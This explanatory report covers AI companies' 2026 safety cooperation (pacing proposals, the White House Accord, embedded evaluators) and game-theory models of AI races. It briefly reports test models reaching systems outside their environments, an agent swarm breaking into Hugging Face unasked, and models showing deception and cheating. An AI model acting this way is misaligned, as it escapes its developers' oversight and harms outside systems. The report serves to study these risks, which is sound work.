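# Why AI companies struggle to cooperate on safety, and how social dynamics shape the perception of AI risk

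## What AI companies mean by cooperating on safety, and what they have agreed so far

A frontier company is one that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose research division Google DeepMind builds Gemini; Meta; and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. They compete for the same customers and investors and for many of the same researchers, but their leaders increasingly say they want to cooperate on safety. Safety cooperation means anything that competing developers do together to reduce the risks of AI, from sharing research to agreeing on limits, so two executives can both favour it while having quite different things in mind.

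Some of the risks come from people who misuse a model, for instance to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Others come from the models themselves, such as loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer reliably correct or stop it. Alignment is the work of making a system's behaviour match what people intend.

A second term, recursive self-improvement, means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. The main worry is that if each model shortens the work of making the next, developers will have less time to examine each one, while the models get harder to examine. Some of this has begun. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified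 tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

Risk perception is how likely and serious people judge a danger to be, which can differ from the actual risk. It matters for cooperation because a company's leaders will make sacrifices to address a danger only if they, their staff, their customers or a government believe it is real.

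### Forms of cooperation, from easy to hard

Publishing safety research is the easiest form of cooperation. A company can do it alone and at little cost, and rivals can adopt whatever works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts on rivals doing so in what he calls a "race to the top", a competition in which good safety practice attracts staff and customers, so rivals copy it.

Sharing information about incidents and threats is harder, because a company has to admit what went wrong. During 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed cases in which a model under test reached systems outside its test environment. Anthropic alone had reported four by the end of September, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies announced these cases publicly after they happened, but it takes more trust for one company to warn the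 others through a confidential channel about a weakness before attackers find it.

Testing each other's models goes even further because each company must give a competitor access to its product, sometimes with safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic tried such testing in 2025.

Common standards require companies to agree on what to test for, how to measure it and which result is good enough to go ahead. Research papers and warnings add to what a company already does, whereas a standard can stop a company from selling a finished model if it fails the test.

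Limits on pace are the hardest to agree on. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A company that agrees to it temporarily gives up some of the progress it competes on, and it will want proof that its rivals have done the same. People often confuse pacing with a pause, which would stop frontier development for a time. Under pacing, companies keep training models but take longer to move from one level of capability to the next.

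### Promises from 2018 to 2025

OpenAI made the most far-reaching promise in its 2018 charter, a short statement of principles. The charter was meant to address the danger that companies racing through the last stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would have no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But the wording left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI, and no other company promised anything in return.

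Five years later, OpenAI suggested something closer to a treaty in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The leading developers could collectively agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. A new international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would support the agreement and have powers to inspect systems and require audits. Companies could voluntarily start on parts of what such an agency might one day require. This proposal to limit the rate of progress predates the events of 2026, but it did not bind any company when it was published.

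In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up something more modest, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which did not include xAI, had signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities in models, threats from people who might misuse them, and worrying capabilities. Standing arrangements like this between direct competitors are rare, but this one is near the easy end of the scale.

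At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But every company writes its own thresholds and judges its own models against them, so the commitments did not create a common standard.

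### The summer of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a report called *When AI Builds Itself*. The company warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years and called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic said it would slow down on the condition that every rival did the same. The software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of the rivals would always refuse. That may be unfair to Anthropic's motive, since a company that slows down alone may only hand its lead to a less careful rival. But Tech Trenches seems right about what happens when every company sets the same condition, because a single refusal releases all of them from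 slowing down.

In July, the AI industry united more easily around keeping AI open than around slowing it down. More than 1,100 people who work in AI signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government for tools to pace automated AI development. Top scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and both companies endorsed the petition, according to press headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. A few days earlier, according to the same newsletter, nearly every major technology company, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, had urged the Trump administration in a letter to protect open-source AI. OpenAI joined that letter after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign it.

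Some slowing had already happened by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the "temporary pace changes" were a good first step. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify across all the frontier companies, but he saw only ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies were not yet using the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders had signed the petition and that it would explain in the coming weeks how it meant to contribute.

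### Amodei's three steps and the answers to them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

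When others called for a pause in 2023, he saw little sense in it because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show deception, cheating and unrequested attacks, so researchers now have examples to work with. He now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

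His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

The first is embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

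Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on such limits, Amodei wanted government support, including a narrow antitrust waiver.

The last kind of cooperation is with authoritarian governments, above all China's. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei set out a ladder of possible agreements. The lowest rung is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons with AI. The next is testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Above that are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and, at the top, a full pause.

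Embedding evaluators is the only one of these steps that a company can take alone. For the others, Amodei was asking rivals, Congress or foreign governments to act.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would bring them in too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support within about two days. Their support counts for less than Altman's because he made a specific commitment, while the press reported only general approval from them. About a day after these responses, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

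Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together on an industry standards body for AI, according to Business Today, which cited a report in The Information. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's employees that the companies would have to create such a body without relying on the US government to lead. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the three could work together on safety without the waiver that Anthropic had proposed. Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear in these accounts, and nothing in them suggests that the three companies discussed a limit on pace, the form of cooperation for which Amodei thought legal cover was most necessary.

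Some critics objected to companies arranging this among themselves. Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes every company to spend less on safety than it would like. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Even granting that Amodei's concern was genuine, he asked why the AI industry should regulate itself.

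### The White House Accord

The government chose self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, Musk for SpaceXAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most of the others use to train their models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

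The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

- technical and operational controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
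- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and receives the reports of the teams and auditors.

They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

None of this has legal force, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, concludes that the accord creates no regulatory requirement, penalty, supervising agency or government certification. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law one day.

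*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other", but the four layers do not have them check one another. Three layers sit inside each company, and the fourth is an auditor whom the company chooses and hires, and who reports to its own board. The arrangement does not give Google access to the findings of OpenAI's auditor, for example. Only the regular meetings bring rivals together. The four layers also do not address the pace of AI development, which is consistent with Trump's earlier rejection of calls for a slowdown on the ground that the United States must keep its lead over China.

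The accord set no dates. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its members met the six signatories. That meeting produced deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

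That calendar is the main published result so far of the meetings the signatories promised in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the task force and the companies also repeated the government's view at the December meeting that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography pose no immediate and widespread threat. There are no shared standards yet. The standards due in January are "internal", and the accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard observed when the companies signed it. Auditors at Meta and Anthropic could therefore both report no problems after checking quite different things.

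### The statements of 30 November

Three days before that meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI had each gone further in writing than the accord does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei moved from voluntary steps by companies to what Congress should require, and outlined a law with five elements. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) gives the details.

- Risk assessment. Companies would assess the risks before they train a new model and before they use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and would have to report serious incidents publicly.
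- Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and threats to national security. A regulator could block a release.
- Embedded evaluators, now as a legal duty for every frontier company.
- Speed limits on recursive self-improvement. For roughly 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve later ones. The responsible agency could lengthen the period.
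- Pacing proper. The law could restrict the computing power that companies spend on raising capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards have caught up. Amodei prefers the thresholds and would let a regulator set them.

The fourth element, a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor, is the newest and least obvious. The concern is that a company will use each model to design the next and finish that one sooner, in a repeating loop. A waiting period sets a minimum length for each turn of the loop, so people have time to study a new model before its work goes into a successor. It does not make any single model less capable. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

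Anthropic has begun a small version of this on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at raising capabilities, though work on alignment and security can continue. It also postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to strengthen its security and improve alignment first, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. He said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with the progress by January. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

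Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though he acknowledges that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October of a delay of more than a month. The blogger does believe the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has shown that a leading company can choose to wait a little, but six weeks is too short to tell whether it would keep waiting while a rival pulled ahead.

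A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. The first principle they propose is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They say the test at the first threshold should be monitorability, roughly whether people can still see and understand what a model is doing.

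A threshold needs a scale. OpenAI's candidate, for use alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage piece by piece (the pieces are called tokens) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that it gave to the token that did come next, then over a passage of *N* tokens

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

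A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that tends to improve as models become more capable. But it depends on which text the model reads and how the developer splits that text into tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Because perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, two models with the same score could also differ a good deal in how dangerous they are.

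OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity over time even though rivals could learn from the figures. It also disclosed that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Where agreement stops

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both want capability thresholds that a company may not pass until it has shown adequate safeguards, and neither side wants development to stop. They differ on who would enforce the rule. Amodei names Congress, a regulator and licensed testers. Altman and Brockman call for shared standards and a commitment from every frontier lab, but don't say what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

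The companies currently share the Forum's agreement on exchanging warnings, the accord with its new deadlines, and talks among three of them about a standards body. Most of the more demanding steps are ones that a single company takes, and can reverse, on its own. These include Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule, OpenAI's September pause, the safety frameworks that each company wrote after Seoul, and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees have. He attributes this largely to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, as one might expect while they are still competing.

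People disagree about whether the companies should go further. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that coordinated pacing would benefit established firms because newcomers could not bear the burdens that come with it. OpenAI also defends competition in its statement, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and keeps power from concentrating. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers the plan a step in the right direction but well short of what is needed. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

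No group of frontier companies has yet agreed on a maximum rate of progress, a threshold at which all of them would stop, or a way to measure how close they are to that threshold. No company has committed to letting competitors inspect its training runs, and the accord has no penalty for signatories that ignore it. Altman and Brockman describe the result at OpenAI, which increasingly makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

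## Why cutting safety can pay in a race: the game-theory models

An AI company may have to decide how careful to be without knowing how careful its rivals are. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions like this, where the best choice depends on what others choose. Researchers have used it to explain how companies that all want safe AI could neglect safety anyway. They call this a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to.

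Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if it competes on everything else. They mostly assume that companies care only about profit, which they find implausible but use as a worst case.

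### Two companies, two choices

Suppose two companies are building similar models, and each can either be careful or rush. If both are careful, each scores 3, where the score counts profit, reputation and everything else the company values. If both rush, neither gets ahead and both have riskier products, so each scores only 1. If only one rushes, it gets to market first and scores 4, and the careful one scores 0.

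| A company's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 3 | 0 |
| It rushes | 4 | 1 |

Rushing earns a company 1 more whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore rush and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if neither had rushed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own choice) is for both to rush.

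A company in this game does better by rushing, even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. If it puts the probability that its rival will be careful at *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* on average and rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is 1 more whatever the value of *p*.

Liability law could lower the 4 to 2 by making a company pay for the accidents its haste causes. So could the prospect of an accident that turned customers and governments against the whole industry, including the company that rushed. The best response to a careful rival would then be to be careful (3 against 2), while the best response to a rushing rival would still be to rush (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. Care is still worth 3*p*, but rushing is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so care is the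 better choice if *p* is above one half.

A company with more rivals needs to trust each of them much more. Suppose it has four, and just one rushing would spoil the benefit of being careful. The company will then be careful only if the chance that all four are careful exceeds one half. If it thinks each is careful with the same probability *q*, independently of the others, it needs *q*⁴ > ½, so *q* must be above about 84 percent. At 80 percent, the chance that all four are careful is only 41 percent, so the company rushes. It needs less trust in each rival if they tend to act alike, for instance because the same law applies to them all.

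Drug makers also gain by being first to market, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers already make drug makers bear much of the cost of their failures. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

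Competition may itself reward some kinds of safety, because safety is part of what makes a product good. This is the hope behind Amodei's race to the top. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that fierce competition should induce considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but not rare catastrophes, because preventing those brings no reliable advantage over rivals. That distinction seems right, since customers notice a chatbot that makes mistakes every day but would not notice if the yearly chance of a disaster fell from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. The market may already have lowered the 4 for ordinary faults but not for loss of control.

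### Five factors that favour cooperation

Call the four payoffs *a* (both careful), *b* (careful alone), *c* (rushing alone) and *d* (both rush). Care pays if

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help cooperation, one for each quantity in this inequality. The table changes one quantity at a time, starting from the assurance game above, in which a company needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

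| Factor | What moves | Example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | from 40 to 60 percent | still 50 percent, but the company now has it |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | from 3 to 4 | 33 percent |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | from 0 to 0.5 | 33 percent |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | from 2 to 1 | 33 percent |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | from 1 to 0.5 | 33 percent |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates these factors with examples from other industries. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that didn't, because noncompliant goods could not be sold there (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB standard gains little, since its plugs won't fit most devices (low advantage). The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 hurt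 the whole American nuclear industry, which then created a body to inspect its own plants (shared downside). Askell and colleagues suggest that this body has done better than a similar scheme in the chemical industry because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions.

The solder and USB examples both depend on an existing standard, and frontier companies have not yet agreed on one. The order of the remedies also matters, because trust by itself changes nothing in the original prisoner's dilemma. Regular meetings between chief executives can help only after something else has made rushing alone less profitable.

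### How the size of the danger changes the game

An August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the danger of AI is itself enough to do this. Let *W* be the value of winning the race to superintelligence, *D* the size of the loss if AI escapes human control and destroys everything, and *P* the probability that the winner's AI does so. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gets

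(1 − *P*)·*W* − *P*·*D*,

which is positive only if *P* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Above the threshold each side would rather pause, provided that the other does. If the other side builds anyway, the danger exists regardless, and building at least gives a chance of being the winner. So the race is a prisoner's dilemma when *P* is low and an assurance game when it is high. How bad it would be to lose to the other side does not affect the threshold, because a side that builds alone cannot lose.

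The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. A reader replied that a powerful person might value winning much more than the essay assumes, since superintelligence could save that person from ageing and death. This would raise *W*, and therefore the threshold.

The essay also uses the same *P* for both sides, but real executives disagree about it. Suppose two executives both think doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the risk at 2 percent and the other at 20 percent. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would prefer that both paused, but knows the first will not, and so builds too.

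At least two AI company leaders have described preferences that fit an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

### Racing to the Precipice

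The games so far treat care as a yes-or-no choice and the companies as equals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops both assumptions, and its model became the standard one for an AI race.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

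Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader sets its safety at *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ. By undercutting as narrowly as possible, the follower gets an AI that works with probability of almost *s* − Δ, so undercutting is worth about that much. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*. Undercutting therefore pays only if

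*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Its safety level is therefore Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Winning that way is worth 0.2 to the follower, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win.

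The leader in this example would choose complete safety if it were alone. It takes a 60 percent risk only because a hostile rival is close behind, and it would take less risk with a larger lead or less enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more in the race than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

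| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50 percent | 78 percent | 67 percent |

Ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, which surprised the researchers. In the first row, a team that knows nothing about its position has little to gain from cutting safety, because a small cut is unlikely to change who wins and makes the AI more dangerous in every case where the team would have won anyway. Once both teams can see their positions, the leader stays completely safe only if its lead is at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. The other races are close enough for corner-cutting to decide them, so the leader has to cut safety. Races with huge leads can't offset these cuts, because a leader that is already completely safe can't become any safer.

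The second row shows that more information doesn't always increase the danger. When enmity and μ are both low, a team that knows only its own weakness takes large risks in case its rival is strong. If it could see that the rival was even weaker, it would take smaller risks.

OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores gives rivals information about its capability, which would add to the danger in a close, hostile race like the one modeled. This result doesn't justify hiding safety work, and it depends heavily on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it later.

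### When companies can respond to each other

Real companies interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that one-shot games probably understate the prospects for cooperation, because in repeated games a company can reward others for being careful and punish them for rushing.

Go back to the prisoner's dilemma with its payoff of 4, and suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one. Both companies are careful until one rushes, after which both rush for good. A company that stays careful earns 3 a round. One that rushes earns 4 once and then 1 a round. Care pays if

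3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which holds whenever δ is at least one third. Repetition can thus sustain care even in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival needs four rounds to notice, the company that rushes collects the 4 four times, and δ has to be at least 76 percent. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game. Recursive self-improvement could therefore weaken the threat of retaliation as well as shorten the time for testing.

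Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a continuous version of this in which two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, below the firms' maximum. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety knowledge covers. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's.

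If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), since the rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, which is more. The outcome depends on where the risk of racing lies in relation to these two costs. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the costs are 0.5 and 1:

- if the risk is below 0.5, the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace together;
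- if it is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in an assurance game;
- if it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

In the middle range, the threat of an all-out race can keep both firms at the safe pace. Secrecy weakens this threat, because a firm that hides its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Both firms will therefore keep to the safe pace only if the delay before a rival can react is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by reporting on internal progress.

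This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. In their model, a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting its own safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can also respond when its rival speeds up, and the rival knows this in advance. Frontier companies release several AI models a year and watch one another closely, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* seems to fit their situation better, at least until one of them thinks it is about to win permanently.

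But more transparency isn't always better, even when firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster comes. In this middle range, quickly seeing whether the rival has stopped can make matters worse, because each firm then prefers to wait and stop second. Stopping first becomes attractive again only if detection is faster still.

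Two earlier models deal with races between countries. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, waiting gives the players time to learn more about the technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examined how investment in safety changes when players are unsure of one another's capabilities.

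### More companies, and degrees of speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The expected value of reaching AGI is positive for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race anyway, because a firm that dropped out would still face the danger its rivals create, without any chance of the prize.

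In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, rather than simply choosing to be careful or careless. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
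|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Two companies race | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Four or five companies race | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Three race, but arriving first matters half as much | 8 percent | 29 months | 49 percent |
| Three race, but arriving first brings no advantage | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
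| Three follow a common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

The top row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the value of a head start so that racing companies would choose 50 percent. The numbers are therefore not forecasts, but comparing the rows shows what drives the race in the model. Under a common rule, a company accepts another month of delay if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25 percent, whereas a racing company requires a reduction of at least 8.3 percent. A small part of this gap arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Nearly all the rest comes from the fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival.

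A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly or not at all. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord, since it would not change how much each company gains from speeding up. In the model, raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent. The companies feel safer and race faster, which offsets part of the benefit.

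Several of these models leave out the extra safety work that companies could do if they slowed down, which matters to advocates of pacing. Gan holds each company's safety effort fixed, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two identical players, also fixes the rate at which they learn to make AI safe. If companies spent the extra time on alignment, as Amodei wants, slowing down would be worth more than these models imply.

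Perhaps the most serious objection is that the companies may not be in this kind of race. Askell and colleagues concede that being first often brings no great advantage. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the regulations are clear. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. Askell and colleagues think their analysis still applies to an endless race, as long as being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage and no company's lead is secure.

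In the baseline of Gan's table, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by about 2.5, and the companies put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. That share falls to 8 percent when arriving first matters half as much. No one has measured the real value of a head start in frontier AI, so anyone who thinks it is small has good reason to find the race models too pessimistic.

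### How people behave in simulated races

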